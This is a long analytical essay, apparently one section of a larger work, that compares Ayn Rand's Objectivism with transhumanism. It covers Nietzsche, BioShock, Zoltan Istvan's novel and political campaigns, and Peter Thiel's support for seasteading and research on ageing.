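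These passages show that Rand admired machines and had no patience with people who thought them dehumanising, but not that she wanted machines to replace the body. A boat can feel like part of the person steering it without changing that person's body. Murnane also accepts that Rand shares the ideal of mastering nature with a much older humanist tradition.

Rand came closer to transhumanism in a journal entry from July 1945. "Perhaps we are really in the process of evolving from apes to Supermen", she wrote, with reason as the mark of the better species. Murnane takes this to imply that she would have welcomed transhumanity. The remark is too slight to support that, because she wrote it privately, began it with "perhaps", and was thinking about the use of reason, not implants or genetic engineering. Murnane also repeats the historian Jennifer Burns's warning that the editors of Rand's posthumous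 books significantly changed her words.

### Nietzsche in both philosophies

Murnane's other philosophical link is Nietzsche, whose *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* describes the Übermensch, or Superman, a being who will surpass humanity. Rand read the book at university, after a cousin told her that Nietzsche had thought of all her ideas first. She still called it "my Bible" in about 1935.

Nietzsche's influence is obvious in Rand's early work. In the 1936 edition of *We the Living*, the heroine, Kira, tells a communist, "I loathe your ideals. I admire your methods." She explains that people who know they are right might as well force their views on millions of fools. When Rand revised the novel in 1959, she kept only Kira's dislike of the ideals.

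Rand made her main break with Nietzsche while writing *The Fountainhead*. In a notebook entry of February 1936, she described its hero, Howard Roark, as a man who "can and will force men to accept him". In the finished novel he says, "I don't propose to force or be forced." She gave the desire for power over others to Gail Wynand, a newspaper owner who believes he controls public opinion. When Wynand uses his papers to defend Roark, his readers turn against him, and he gives in and discovers that they had controlled him all along. From then on, Rand's heroes want power over nature and themselves, but not over other people.

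Rand did not break completely with Nietzsche. She later said that Aristotle was the only philosopher to whom she owed a debt, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she used a line from Nietzsche to sum up the spirit of *The Fountainhead* in her introduction to its 25th-anniversary edition: "The noble soul has reverence for itself".

Transhumanists disagree about how much they owe Nietzsche. Max More says Nietzsche influenced him directly, including in his Extropian principles, though he rejects Nietzsche's idea that everything repeats forever because it is incompatible with continual progress. Nick Bostrom sees only superficial similarities and thinks transhumanism is closer to John Stuart Mill's liberalism. Bill Hibbard argues that the Superman is so satisfied with life that he needs no improvement, whereas posthumans would be real beings still trying to improve. Hibbard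 also considers Nietzsche a poor guide to the inequality that enhancement might cause, because Nietzsche showed little interest in making the strong help the weak.

The shared influence of Nietzsche is weak evidence that the philosophies belong together, because Rand and More took different things from him. Rand kept his reverence for the exceptional individual and his attack on altruism, while More was inspired by the idea that humanity is something to overcome. Nietzsche calls man "a bridge and not an end", but Rand insists that every person is an end in themselves. These statements do not strictly contradict each other, since a person can have full moral worth now and still hope to develop into something better. However, Rand's heroes, such as Galt, want to live their own lives and have no interest in preparing the way for a superior species.

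Nietzsche also gives transhumanism's opponents an argument. In a passage Murnane quotes, the bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi warn that posthumans might regard ordinary people as savages, fit for slavery or slaughter. The science writer Ronald Bailey replies that unenhanced humans have often treated each other this way, and that liberal institutions would have to protect everyone's rights, as they do now. Rand's mature philosophy supports Bailey's position. She thought people differed greatly in ability, but that greater ability gave no one the right to use force against others.

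### From use to support

Finally, Murnane argues that Rand's work supports a posthuman vision "precisely because it has supported a posthuman vision" in the minds of Extropians and of writers such as Zoltan Istvan, whose novel *The Transhumanist Wager* borrows heavily from *Atlas Shrugged*. Murnane concedes that this "may be a solipsistic argument" but says that it remains a fact. "Circular" would be more accurate, because the conclusion repeats the premise.

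Rand's novels have certainly supported transhumanists by encouraging them and giving them arguments, but it does not follow that her philosophy gives good reasons to believe in transhumanism. The argument seems to work because "support" can mean either. Murnane is more interested in the encouragement, and says that Rand would probably have backed some posthuman aims and "certainly not" others.

A movement can draw on Rand without her philosophy supporting its views. Murnane describes how members of the Tea Party, the conservative movement that grew after 2009, adopted her as an inspiration, although many of them were Christians and she was a firm atheist. They embraced her defence of small government and ignored what she said about God. If use were enough to establish support, her philosophy would support Christian conservatism as well as transhumanism. Stolyarov's argument about ageing is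 better evidence because readers can check each step against what Rand wrote, and it does not depend on whether any transhumanist had read her.

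## Two fictions that join Rand to human enhancement

Two works of popular fiction combine Rand's ideas with human enhancement for opposite purposes. *BioShock*, a 2007 video game, is set in an undersea city founded on principles close to hers, where an unregulated trade in genetic enhancements has led to civil war. Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* (2013) retells much of *Atlas Shrugged* with a transhumanist hero who conquers the world and brings death under control.

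### The city of Rapture

The player of *BioShock* survives a plane crash in the Atlantic in 1960, swims to a lighthouse and rides a submersible down to a city called Rapture. On the way, its founder, Andrew Ryan, asks in a recording whether a man is "entitled to the sweat of his brow". Ryan complains that Washington would give it to the poor, the Vatican to God and Moscow to everyone. In Rapture people keep what they earn, and neither censors nor "petty morality" may hold back artists and scientists.

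Murnane lists what BioShock borrows from Rand. Ryan's name sounds like hers, and like her he left Russia for America. When Congress tried to nationalise a forest he owned, he burned it down, much as Roark dynamited Cortlandt. Rapture is a version of Galt's Gulch, which Rand also called Atlantis.

*No Gods or Kings* (Crecente, 2014) reports that Ken Levine, the game's director and lead writer, first wanted a closed environment that players could explore completely. He chose an underwater city, and only then asked himself who would want to live there. He had been reading Rand, and her certainty reminded him of a comic-book villain.

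### How the trade in enhancements leads to war

The enhancements depend on ADAM, a substance that turns ordinary cells into adaptable stem cells. Vending machines sell "plasmids", injections that rewrite users' DNA and let them shoot fire or lightning from their hands. Plasmids are addictive, and their side effects include blindness, insanity and death. Heavy users turn into "Splicers", violent addicts who have lost most of their ability to reason. ADAM's makers have altered the bodies of young girls, called "Little Sisters", to produce it.

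Ryan refuses to regulate any of this. In one recorded message he admits there is blood on the streets but insists, "I will dictate no laws", because he thinks a government would never stop growing once he allowed one.

Rapture also has poor people, because a city of would-be industrialists still needs cleaners. A smuggler named Frank Fontaine gives them beds and soup at his Home for the Poor, and they become his army. When Fontaine starts to beat Ryan in business, Ryan uses government power to take over his company. Fontaine then takes the name Atlas and poses as a champion of the workers. In Shacknews' *Ken Levine on BioShock*, Levine explains that the war began on New Year's Eve, when the poor armed themselves with plasmids and attacked the rich.

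The player's character discovers that he is a product of the same science. Fontaine had him engineered to obey any order that begins "Would you kindly". Ryan, who knows this, orders the character to kill him, and the player has no control during the killing. Rand thought morality began with the choice to think, a choice this genetically engineered man cannot make.

### Whether the game refutes Objectivism

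Levine has denied for years that he meant to attack Rand. He told Crecente that he was closer to her on religion and politics than to any other philosopher, and called the game "a cautionary tale about wholesale, unquestioning belief in something". Many years later, in Suderman's interview *Ken Levine on BioShock, Ayn Rand, and Libertarianism*, he described himself as a big believer in market economies who wanted to imagine completely unregulated commerce and ask where regulation becomes necessary.

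These are different themes. If the danger is certainty, the first game could have used any ideology, and *BioShock 2*, made by another team, replaces Ryan with a collectivist who does just as much harm. The question about regulation is aimed more directly at Rand. Some critics read the first game as an answer to her. Kuhn, in *The Architecture of Bioshock as Metaphor for Ayn Rand's Objectivism*, describes it as an antithesis to her theory.

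Yaron Brook of the Ayn Rand Institute, who had not played the game, told Crecente that Levine was "setting it up to fail" by assuming that every absolute system ends in disaster. He also disputed the idea that people must be flawed. But he thought the game had probably sent more young people to Rand's books, and he welcomed that.

Rapture is a poor test of Rand's politics because it lacks institutions that she considered essential. Levine calls it "ultra anarcho-capitalist", and Rand rejected anarchism. The police and courts she called for in her essays would have rescued the Little Sisters, who are children and cannot consent, and punished any seller who hid that a plasmid causes blindness. The game is a better criticism of Galt's Gulch, which needs only one judge, who has no cases, because everyone there already shares the same values.

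Ryan later breaks her rules in the other direction. He bans religion, and near one entrance the player finds the body of a man killed for smuggling Bibles. Rand despised religion but did not want to outlaw it. She also would not have let a ruler seize a competitor's business, as Ryan does. Levine told Shacknews that Ryan "sacrifices his ideals" at that point, and that his death is a kind of penance. The game therefore largely shows a ruler who abandons Objectivism.

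Murnane doesn't think this rescues Rand. Objectivists say their society would become possible once enough people accepted Rand's ethics, but Murnane replies that people want incompatible things and will never agree that much. This is a strong objection to a society without laws, which depends on nearly everyone behaving well. It is weaker against the limited state Rand describes in her essays, which has courts to deal with people who behave badly. Rand would still need to explain what stops the people who run that state from doing what Ryan did.

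The plasmids themselves are a harder problem for an Objectivist. Suppose an adult buys a plasmid whose label lists every side effect, becomes addicted and attacks a neighbour. Rand's law could punish the attack, but the sale involved neither force nor fraud. An Objectivist could treat the sale as a threat to the neighbours, like the smallpox in the garden shed, but only once somebody knew the danger, and Ryan's customers were the ones who discovered it. An Objectivist would also advise against the purchase, since buying a product that destroys reason goes against self-interest in Rand's sense, but in Rapture that advice would have come too late for many buyers.

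The plasmid trade illustrates the gap in Rand's politics that Marc Geddes had found. It can't refute her philosophy, because no story can when its author chooses the outcome. Levine decided that Rapture would fall, just as Rand decided that Galt's strike would succeed.

### A transhumanist *Atlas Shrugged*

Istvan, a Hungarian-American journalist, self-published the novel *The Transhumanist Wager*. On Goodreads he called himself "a dedicated Ayn Rand reader", promoted the novel as the *Atlas Shrugged* of transhumanism, and said that it applied many of her ideas and expanded on others she had missed.

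Istvan took much of his cast from *The Fountainhead*. Rand's novel opens with "Howard Roark laughed", and Istvan's with "Jethro Knights growled". Roark is standing above a lake, and soon looks at the granite and trees as building materials. Knights is on a yacht beneath a seventy-foot wave that is about to kill him. Murnane thinks these scenes show the main difference between the books, which is that Rand treats nature as something to use and Istvan treats it as a threat to life. Knights also has a conformist college rival, like Roark's rival Peter Keating. Knights's chief enemy is Reverend Belinas, a power-hungry preacher modelled on Ellsworth Toohey, the socialist critic who tries to ruin Roark.

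The plot is closer to *Atlas Shrugged*, at least until the end.

| | *Atlas Shrugged* | *The Transhumanist Wager* |
|---|---|---|
| What the government suppresses | Production and trade | Research into longer life and enhancement |
| The refuge | Galt's Gulch, a hidden valley | Transhumania, a floating city |
| Who goes there | The country's ablest people | 10,000 scientists and innovators |
| How the old order falls | The strikers withdraw their work | Knights's drones destroy its institutions |
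| The hero's speech | On the radio, explaining the strike | On television, announcing the end of death |
| What follows | The strikers return to the world to trade | Knights rules the world for 17 years |

Transhumania has no trade unions, welfare or "freebies", and within a few years its scientists are far ahead of those in the rest of the world. Unlike Ryan, Knights does not have to govern people who disagree with him, because Istvan has him admit only people who share his goals.

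### The omnipotender

Knights calls his ideal person an "omnipotender", someone who strives to become all-powerful. Istvan later condensed a similar ethic into "three laws of transhumanism", which Redding (2014) quotes in *Relational Transhumanism*. The first law requires transhumanists to safeguard their own existence "above all else". The second requires them to pursue omnipotence as quickly as they can without breaking the first.

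The first law sounds like Rand, but her heroes will risk death for what they love. Knights puts staying alive ahead of everything else because a mortal being can't become all-powerful.

The second law takes Knights much further from Rand. In a 2013 review for IEET, Stolyarov, who had tried to unite Objectivism with Extropianism, wondered whether "power" meant the ability to achieve one's goals or control over other people. Rand's heroes want only the first, but Knights wants both. In the novel, he seeks "a universal dictatorship—or at least a draw—over everything and everyone", and he believes in other people's rights only if they have the power to enforce them.

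Suppose he needs a rare compound for a treatment that would stop him ageing, and the only owner refuses to sell. Rand would have him make a better offer, look elsewhere or do without, even if he died as a result. Under Knights's ethic, he should take it if he is strong enough.

Life extension makes it harder for Rand to reject theft on grounds of self-interest alone. A man of 40 who respects the owner's refusal might lose four decades of life in an ordinary world and thousands of years in Istvan's. With so much to gain, one successful theft could seem to be in his interest. The number of years matters less if respect for others is itself part of living rationally.

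Istvan's own view of morality allows for this sort of urgency. "Morality is often defined by the amount of time we have left", he said in the Singularity Weblog interview *Zoltan Istvan*. Rand's ban on starting force, by contrast, has no exception for people who are running out of time.

### Where Knights breaks Rand's rule

For most of the novel, Knights's enemies use force first. The American government declares a "War on Transhumanism", Belinas's followers murder scientists, and a bomb meant for Knights kills Zoe Bach, the doctor he loves. Warships from many countries then surround Transhumania and attack. Rand would have allowed Knights to fight back, as she would any victim of force.

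After defeating the fleet, Knights sends drones to destroy the world's political institutions and its major religious and historical monuments. One missile hits the Vatican while hundreds of believers are praying in St Peter's Square. In *The Transhumanist Wager and the terrifying struggle for the future*, Prisco writes that Knights would defend himself by saying that others started the war and that he warned people to leave.

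Stolyarov dates the break with Rand to this offensive. He argues that Transhumania had the technology to kill only those who had attacked it or planned the attacks, and could have left everyone else alone. He is right, because the worshippers praying in a square were not attacking the city, and their governments could no longer threaten it by then.

Even if we accept Knights's defence of the missiles, his later actions need a separate justification. He abolishes every government and makes himself dictator. He decides who may have children, punishes ignorance with heavy fines and hard labour, and keeps taxes compulsory, though low. These laws bind billions of people who never attacked him, so they cannot count as retaliation. He allows elections after 17 years, once he is satisfied that "everyone gets it". He resembles the Kira of the first edition of *We the Living*, who admired the communists'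 methods, more than he resembles Galt.

### How transhumanists received the novel

Zoltan Istvan's novel *The Transhumanist Wager* became a surprise best-seller on Amazon. Istvan has used the comparison with Rand to promote it, and his page for the book quotes a Yahoo News description of it as "a modern version of Atlas Shrugged".

Transhumanist reviewers mostly enjoyed the story but disagreed about its hero. Prisco, a self-described radical transhumanist, had "mixed love/hate feelings". He called Knights a modern John Galt and Transhumania "the ultimate Galt's Gulch", but thought Knights was as much a fundamentalist as Belinas. His main objection was that Knights treated other people as expendable. Stolyarov highly recommended the novel, but wrote that Galt "would have been gentler" and preferred to read it as a warning of what persecution might provoke. IEET's *Book Review* is more favourable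 and asks readers to judge Knights's actions in light of that persecution. Redding, a Christian transhumanist, answered Istvan's three laws with an article whose subtitle calls interdependence "the rule, not the exception".

So even Stolyarov, the reviewer with the closest ties to Objectivism, did not want Knights's version of it. Istvan may not have wanted all of it either. He told Prisco his main aim was to draw young people away from fantasy and towards careers in science.

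### Istvan's campaigns, 2014 to 2026

Unlike Knights, Istvan has tried to win power through elections. In 2014 he announced that he would run for president as head of the new Transhumanist Party. He wanted to give scientists the resources to overcome ageing and death within 15 to 20 years, which Rand would have been unlikely to see as a job for government. According to Closer to Truth's *Zoltan Istvan*, he then ran for governor of California as a Libertarian in 2018, for the Republican presidential nomination in 2020, and again for governor, as a Democrat, in 2026. He did not reach November's election for governor, for which Steve Hilton and Xavier Becerra qualified, according to LAist's *Republican Steve Hilton to face Becerra in November in race for governor* (2026).

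Zoltan Istvan's 2026 platform, set out in his campaign's *Issues*, has little in common with Transhumania's economy. He promised a universal basic income for every US citizen living legally in California, funded partly by taxing the work of robots and AI. He also wanted free public college and fines for insurers that charged unreasonable rates. Rand would have called the basic income unearned and the fines an attack on free trade, but she would have agreed with him about cutting building rules and some taxes. Free education is the only welfare measure Knights might have supported, since he provides it to the whole world.

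Istvan supports a basic income because he expects machines to replace half of California's workers by 2030 and almost everyone soon afterwards. He says he was calling for one long before Andrew Yang's presidential campaign made the idea famous, so his move to the Democrats does not explain his support. Job losses on that scale would be a serious problem for the trader principle, which works only for people who have something to trade. Rand would answer that need gives nobody a claim on the robots' owners, and that those without work would have to rely on savings, investments or voluntary charity. Istvan evidently came to think that this would not be enough.

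## Peter Thiel: leaving politics, floating cities and longer life

In 2008, five years before Istvan published his novel featuring a floating city, Peter Thiel gave $500,000 to the Seasteading Institute, a non-profit that hoped to found independent communities on the high seas (Rogelberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel is leading investment in an ocean data center*). Thiel co-founded PayPal and made the first outside investment in Facebook. He has also paid for research on ageing, so he has funded both something like Galt's Gulch and a transhumanist cause. He read Rand in the late 1980s and later wrote that her heroes were fake.

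### Escaping from politics

Thiel explained why he wanted new places to live in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for the Cato Institute's online journal, Cato Unbound. He wrote that he still held the convictions of his teenage years and opposed high taxes, totalitarian government and "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". But he had changed his mind about how to achieve his goals, and wrote, "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible."

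Thiel believes that the highest good requires freedom, and argues that most voters do not want it, at least in economic life. At Stanford he had started a student newspaper to win people over, but he later decided that it had mainly reached people who already agreed with him. The financial crisis of 2008 made him more pessimistic. He thought government had encouraged reckless borrowing by insuring people against the consequences, and had responded to the crash with more borrowing and more government. If voters will always choose this, he argues, libertarians cannot win by persuading them. They cannot emigrate either, because no "truly free places" remain, so they need technology that opens up new ones.

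Thiel's argument is weakest where he moves from disappointing elections to the claim that freedom and democracy are incompatible. He calls the 1920s the last decade in which anyone could be genuinely optimistic about American politics, and says that the growth of welfare and women's right to vote have since made "capitalist democracy" a contradiction in terms. But Prohibition lasted throughout that decade, and Thiel himself objects, in a note he added later, to the government imprisoning people for using mild drugs. He also doesn't name a country without elections that protects freedom better. His remark about women drew the angriest replies. In the later note, he said that no class of people should lose the vote, though he had "little hope that voting will make things better".

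Thiel considered cyberspace, outer space and the sea as places to escape politics. PayPal's founders had hoped to create a world currency beyond any government's control, and Facebook let people form communities across borders, but he conceded that an escape into cyberspace may be "more imaginary than real". Outer space has unlimited room, but rockets had improved so little since the 1960s that he did not expect a libertarian future there before the second half of this century. He thought the technology for floating settlements was more tentative than the internet but much more realistic than space travel, and he was sure that enough people would live on them.

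Thiel does not mention Rand in the essay. He comes closest to her when he writes that the fate of the world may depend on "a single person who builds or propagates the machinery of freedom". That person sounds like one of her prime movers, but *The Machinery of Freedom* is the title of a book by David Friedman, the economist who proposed private police and courts. Unlike Thiel, Rand never gave up on persuasion, because she thought political change had to begin with philosophy. A critic in Slate described Thiel's beliefs as "unapologetic selfishness and economic Darwinism", which is how many people would describe Rand's. But Thiel defends freedom in the essay and writes almost nothing about self-interest.

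### Patri Friedman's competing governments

Thiel was replying to Patri Friedman, a software engineer and the son of David Friedman and grandson of Milton Friedman. According to The Independent, Patri Friedman and another engineer, Wayne Gramlich, had been working on floating settlements since the early 2000s. In *Beyond Folk Activism* (2009), Friedman argues that people try to change politics by talking to one another because this worked in small bands of hunter-gatherers. He says modern policies result from incentives, so he considers the Libertarian Party, Ron Paul's presidential campaign and even academic research useless for achieving liberty.

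Friedman wanted to change the incentives by making it cheap to leave. Suppose a floating town of 300 people raises its yearly fee from $5,000 to $8,000 per person. Residents who object can have a tug tow their homes to a cheaper town. If 120 leave, the original town collects $1.44 million a year, down from $1.5 million. Carly Jackson, the Seasteading Institute's operations manager, told Metro Silicon Valley that you would "vote with your house".

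This idea owes little to Rand. In May 2009, when the institute was about a year old, Friedman wrote that he had spent most of his career as a libertarian mocking Objectivism and was only now reading *Atlas Shrugged*. Econlib (2009) reproduces his remarks. He loved the novel, above all for showing how bad laws turn honest people into outlaws, though he liked Galt's speech least. But he complained that Rand treats certainty as strength and doubt as weakness, and in a comment underneath he called her philosophy "ridiculous".

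Rand mattered more to Jackson, who credits the novels with leading her to libertarianism and, through it, to the institute. "Galt's Gulch feels very limited to me now, because it's landlocked," she said. Her account is good evidence that Rand brought people to seasteading, but the man who designed the project she joined had not read *Atlas Shrugged*.

### From the open sea to a lagoon

According to Conan's *French Polynesia Agrees to “SeaSteading” Proposal to Build A Floating City*, Thiel gave the institute $1.7 million in all. Several of his colleagues joined him on its board. The institute planned to float a prototype near San Francisco in 2010, but PMI's *Making Waves* reports that it never appeared. Thiel left the board in 2011, and the next year the institute gave up on the open ocean. Its director, Randy Hencken, later explained in Reason's *Seasteading in Paradise* that "we didn't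 have a billion dollars to build a floating city" and that the institute would have to deal with governments.

In 2017 the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with French Polynesia, and its partners formed a company, Blue Frontiers, to build in a lagoon there. Bloomberg's *Floating Island Project Pushes On, Without Peter Thiel's Support* (2018) describes a dozen platforms at $5 million each, with homes, offices and restaurants for 200 to 300 people. The total would have been $60 million, or $200,000 to $300,000 per resident. PMI gives the total area as 7,500 square metres, so 300 residents would have had 25 square metres each, including their share of the offices and restaurants.

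Blue Frontiers raised $1.4 million in July 2018 by selling digital tokens that gave buyers a claim to residency and a vote on the islands' charters. The sale covered a little over 2 per cent of what the platforms would cost. Thiel bought no tokens and had given no money since 2014. In 2017 he told the New York Times that floating cities were "not quite feasible from an engineering perspective".

The project soon collapsed, and people disagree about why. The Seasteading Institute blames a crash in cryptocurrencies and misinformation that it says a small minority of French Polynesians spread during an election. In Bloomberg's *A Plan to Build Islands Off the Coast of Tahiti*, a co-founder of Blue Frontiers also mentions setbacks in the negotiations, and the reporter mentions citizens' fears of "tech colonization". The historian Raymond Craib writes that local representatives learned of the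 plan only in early 2018 and quickly stopped it (PM Press, 2021). Even with the islanders' full support, Blue Frontiers would have lacked nearly all the money it needed.

A separate company, Ocean Builders, got people to live at sea. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski and Supranee Thepdet occupied a small floating cabin off Phuket, until the Thai authorities declared it a threat to national sovereignty and the navy removed it. Isabelle Simpson argues that the cabin was a space of freedom only to the extent that its occupants "performed freedom", convincingly enough to attract investors and provoke the Thai state. In her view, the company was turning freedom into a product. Ocean Builders later switched to making floating homes. Hakai Magazine's *The Quest for a Floating Utopia* describes a steel beam in its workshop that would one day hold a 3D printer for the walls.

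Thiel has since backed another ocean project, though not one where people will live or govern themselves. In May 2026 he led a $140 million investment in Panthalassa, a start-up whose floating steel structures generate electricity from waves to run AI servers cooled by seawater. Rogelberg reports that the company plans to put its latest version in the northern Pacific this year and start commercial operation in 2027.

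### A seastead beside Galt's Gulch

*Atlas Swam* (Steinberg, Nyman and Caraccioli, 2012) compares seasteading to Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* in its title. The valley in her novel and a seastead are broadly similar, since both offer productive people somewhere to go when they have had enough of their government, but they differ in the details.

| | Galt's Gulch | Seastead on the open ocean | The French Polynesian plan |
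|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The banker Midas Mulligan owns the valley and sells plots | Residents own homes they can move | Token holders get a claim to residency on a company's platforms |
| Law | No state, and a judge who has never had a case | Each seastead makes its own rules | A semi-autonomous zone inside an existing state |
| Defence | Rays that hide the valley from aircraft | No settled answer | The host state |
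| Outside trade | Little, because the valley grows its own food and Galt's motor supplies power | Supplies, repairs and customers from land | The same, with land close by |

Rand is vague about how property works in the valley. Lee (2015), in a chapter-by-chapter critique of the novel, asks why Mulligan sells land at all when Objectivist morality would let him keep it and live off the rents. One answer is that he likes his neighbours and wants them to stay. That is a good reason in Rand's ethics, but it would not bind an heir or a buyer who cared less about them.

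A seastead fits the view of law in Rand's essays better than the valley in *Atlas Shrugged* does. If each platform has one government, her objection to rival police forces does not apply on board, but it does apply when people move between platforms. A resident could borrow $50,000 from a neighbour, unhook the house and float to a town that refuses to enforce the debt. Being able to leave easily keeps governments honest, but it also helps people who cheat. The seasteads could agree to enforce each other's contracts, but then a resident could no longer escape every rule by leaving.

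The novel relies most on invented technology to explain how the valley can defend itself and do without outside trade. Galt invents the rays that hide the valley and the motor that powers it. Without the rays, the government would find the strikers as easily as the Thai navy found the cabin off Phuket, and without the motor, the strikers would have to buy fuel from the people they had left. The seasteaders had no such inventions, and by 2018 Blue Frontiers had concluded that a settlement had to float near land to get supplies and repairs at an affordable cost.

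Alan Clardy, who analysed Galt's Gulch as a utopia in 2012, thought such comparisons were worth making because libertarian dreams inspire real political action. Clardy assessed whether the valley's arrangements are consistent, complete and stable, and whether its psychology and sociology are sound, and found it lacking on every count. Stability matters most here. The strikers get along because Galt invites only people who share his values. Friedman's design does better because it allows for disagreement and lets residents leave. It does worse on completeness, because it leaves the hard questions of defence and debt to whoever builds the platforms.

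Steinberg and colleagues conclude that seasteading "unwittingly reinforces the structures it seeks to escape". The French Polynesian project supports this conclusion, because The Seasteading Institute set out to leave states behind and ended up asking one for a special economic zone. In a passage that appears on the institute's *Press Mentions* page, the novelist China Miéville accuses seasteaders of presenting "the disinclination to pay tax" as a matter of principle. This would not embarrass an Objectivist, since Rand thought compulsory taxation was wrong in principle. The charge is stronger if seasteaders still expect a coastguard to rescue them and a hospital ashore to treat them.

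### Charter cities and network states

After the ocean proved too expensive, people who shared Friedman's aims looked for land. In 2019 Friedman launched Pronomos Capital, a fund backed by Thiel and others that invests in charter cities, new towns where the host country allows different laws, usually to attract business. The investor Balaji Srinivasan popularised another idea, the "network state", in a 2022 book. It would begin as an online community in cyberspace, one of Thiel's three frontiers from 2009, then buy land in several places inside existing countries and eventually seek diplomatic recognition. In a July 2025 article that the Seasteading Institute quotes, the magazine Observer said that seasteading had faded but that the institute had "seeded a vision of privatized governance".

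Most of these projects can be explained without Rand. Their founders talk mostly about better rules and competition between governments, which are Friedman's themes. Galt's Gulch Chile, a libertarian settlement near Santiago, did invoke her. It began selling plots in the early 2010s. By 2014 buyers were accusing its managers of fraud, and some discovered that they had no legal title to the land they had paid for. The buyers needed the courts of an ordinary state, unlike the residents of Rand's fictional valley, where the judge is idle because nobody cheats.

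### Thiel's money for longer life

Thiel funded research on ageing before he funded seasteads. In 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which Aubrey de Grey had co-founded to support work on reversing ageing. He also knew the transhumanists personally. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes him as an adviser to the Singularity Institute, which grew out of Yudkowsky's email list. Its reporter first met Thiel at a party in his home for the institute's annual conference. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post from the LessWrong community, calls him an early funder of the institute and of "a lot of anti-aging research".

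His stated reasons are brief. In the 2009 essay he listed the acceptance of death, along with taxes and totalitarianism, among the things he opposed. *Peter Thiel Recommended Books*, a page on the Most Recommended Books website, quotes his praise for *100 Plus*, Sonia Arrison's book on longer lives, for showing "why we should fight for life instead of accepting decay as inevitable".

These reasons are compatible with Rand's ethics but do not come from it. Thiel objects to the resigned view that, because nobody can defeat death, nobody should fight it. Stolyarov, by contrast, argued from life as the highest value.

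His Christianity is another possible source. First Things' *The Wisdom of Peter Thiel* mentions his faith in God, and he has said that the New Testament influenced him more than the Old. Paul calls death "the last enemy" in his first letter to the Corinthians, so a Christian has grounds for refusing to accept it. But Paul expected God to defeat death by raising the dead, and that belief doesn't require anyone to fund research on aging. Rand might well have approved of funding such research, though she would have rejected the resurrection.

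Thiel's belief that the future of technology is not fixed, for good or ill, best explains the donations. In 2009 he warned libertarians against supposing that technology has "a momentum or will of its own". In the last chapter of *Zero to One* (Thiel and Masters, 2014), a book on start-ups based on his Stanford course, he applies the same warning to the Singularity. Ray Kurzweil thinks the Singularity is inevitable and that people need only prepare for it. Thiel and his co-author, Blake Masters, reply that "the future won't happen on its own". Diehl's *Deconstructing the Worldview of Peter Thiel* lists technological determinism among Thiel's beliefs, but both passages contradict that. If people may or may not solve ageing, it makes sense to pay someone to try, and an atheist, a Christian and an Objectivist could all accept that reasoning.

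### "Her heroes were fake"

The website Most Recommended Books also has Thiel's most favourable remark about Rand. He says that when he first read her in the late 1980s "it felt pretty crazy", but that in recent decades it had in many ways "felt much more correct". The site doesn't date the quotation. *Zero to One* helps to interpret it, because Thiel explains there what he thinks Rand got right and wrong.

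Thiel and Masters agree with Rand that some people are irreplaceable. Their example is Apple, which nearly went bankrupt under experienced executives, recovered after Steve Jobs returned in 1997, and by 2012 was the most valuable company in the world. They conclude that businesses need founders and should tolerate strange ones. They also compare companies that create new technology to feudal monarchies.

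But their founder is in more danger than Rand's. They argue that early societies held off violence by blaming one person for everything, and that they often worshipped the victim before the killing. They suggest that kings began as scapegoats who managed to delay their own execution. Crowds treat celebrities and founders similarly, praising Howard Hughes or Bill Gates and then turning on them. Their argument resembles that of the French thinker René Girard, who believed that people learn what to want by imitating each other, become rivals, and make peace by uniting against a victim. Thiel admires Girard and has said that Girard's followers felt they "had figured out the truth about the world".

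Thiel and Masters write that great founders matter because they bring out the best work in everyone at the company, but that this is no reason to worship Rand's "prime movers", who claim to be independent of everybody around them. They call Rand a "merely half-great writer" because "her villains were real, but her heroes were fake", and add, "There is no Galt's Gulch. There is no secession from society."

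In *Heroes and villains*, a post on the libertarian blog Samizdata, Micklethwait agreed with Thiel about both Rand's heroes and her villains, but several commenters disagreed. One answered that her characters think for themselves but still trade with and care about other people. Edward Cline called Thiel's line "a psychological confession" and asked whether he had never met anyone heroic. Another thought real villains and cardboard heroes were to be expected, because virtue looks much the same in everyone while people go wrong in many different ways.

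The first reply is the best. Rand's heroes depend on trade, and the independence she admires is independence of judgement. Rand had also made Thiel's warning in *The Fountainhead*, where the newspaper owner Gail Wynand is much like the founder who has "mistaken the crowd's worship—or jeering—for the truth".

Thiel and Masters have a better case against Galt's valley than against Rand's heroes. If a founder's chief gift is getting good work out of other people, founders who withdrew to Colorado would have little chance to use it. Galt could answer that he has brought the best people with him. But Jobs needed far more engineers, suppliers and customers for the iPhone than one valley could hold, and Rearden would too if he wanted to make steel for a continent.

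"There is no secession from society" is a surprising statement from Thiel, who had called for an escape from politics five years earlier. The two statements are compatible if politics means elections and states, and society means everyone a person works and trades with. A seastead that kept trading would then escape politics without leaving society. But Thiel had probably also lost confidence in the plan. He had left the institute's board by 2011, and he stopped donating in the year the book came out. In a 2018 interview that Rogelberg quotes, he talked about founding a country mainly as a way to remind people how differently they would design California if they could start again.

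### Reason and the crowd

Thiel stayed on good terms with Rand's followers despite the criticism. The Atlas Society honoured him at its gala in November 2021, where he gave a talk. Peter Robinson read parts of it back to him the following month in an interview for the Hoover Institution. Thiel had said in the talk that New York had held ticker-tape parades for sports teams and health workers in the twenty-first century, but none for an individual. He took this as a sign that America had become more collectivist and more suspicious of people with unusual ideas, a complaint much like Rand's.

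He also said that his good reason for calling himself a libertarian was that he believed in less government and more individual rights. His bad reason was that the label was "a somewhat cowardly way of saying that you're a loser", who will never win and whom others can safely leave alone. He told Robinson that nobody in Silicon Valley had minded his support for Ron Paul, but that backing Donald Trump was much more dangerous. He had recommended giving up on politics in 2009, but now thought that doing so could be a way of avoiding a fight.

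Thiel, however, defends the individual on different grounds from Rand's. He told Robinson that in the Greek and Roman tradition a community of wise people is trusted to find the truth, while in the Bible crowds are always treated with scepticism. In his examples, Joseph is right and his brothers are wrong, everyone at the Tower of Babel is wrong, and the crowd abandons Christ. "Reason tells us to believe in the wisdom of crowds," he said, and revelation tells us to doubt it. Tyler Cowen interviewed him about his "political theology" on Conversations with Tyler in 2024 and suggested that he was really a Calvinist.

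Girard's influence on Thiel supports the same conclusion. *Ayn Rand's Atlas Shrugged*, a hostile Intercollegiate Studies Institute essay that draws on Girard to interpret the novel, opens with Girard's call for "victory over Promethean pride". By contrast, Rand's hero in *Anthem* takes the name Prometheus as an honour.
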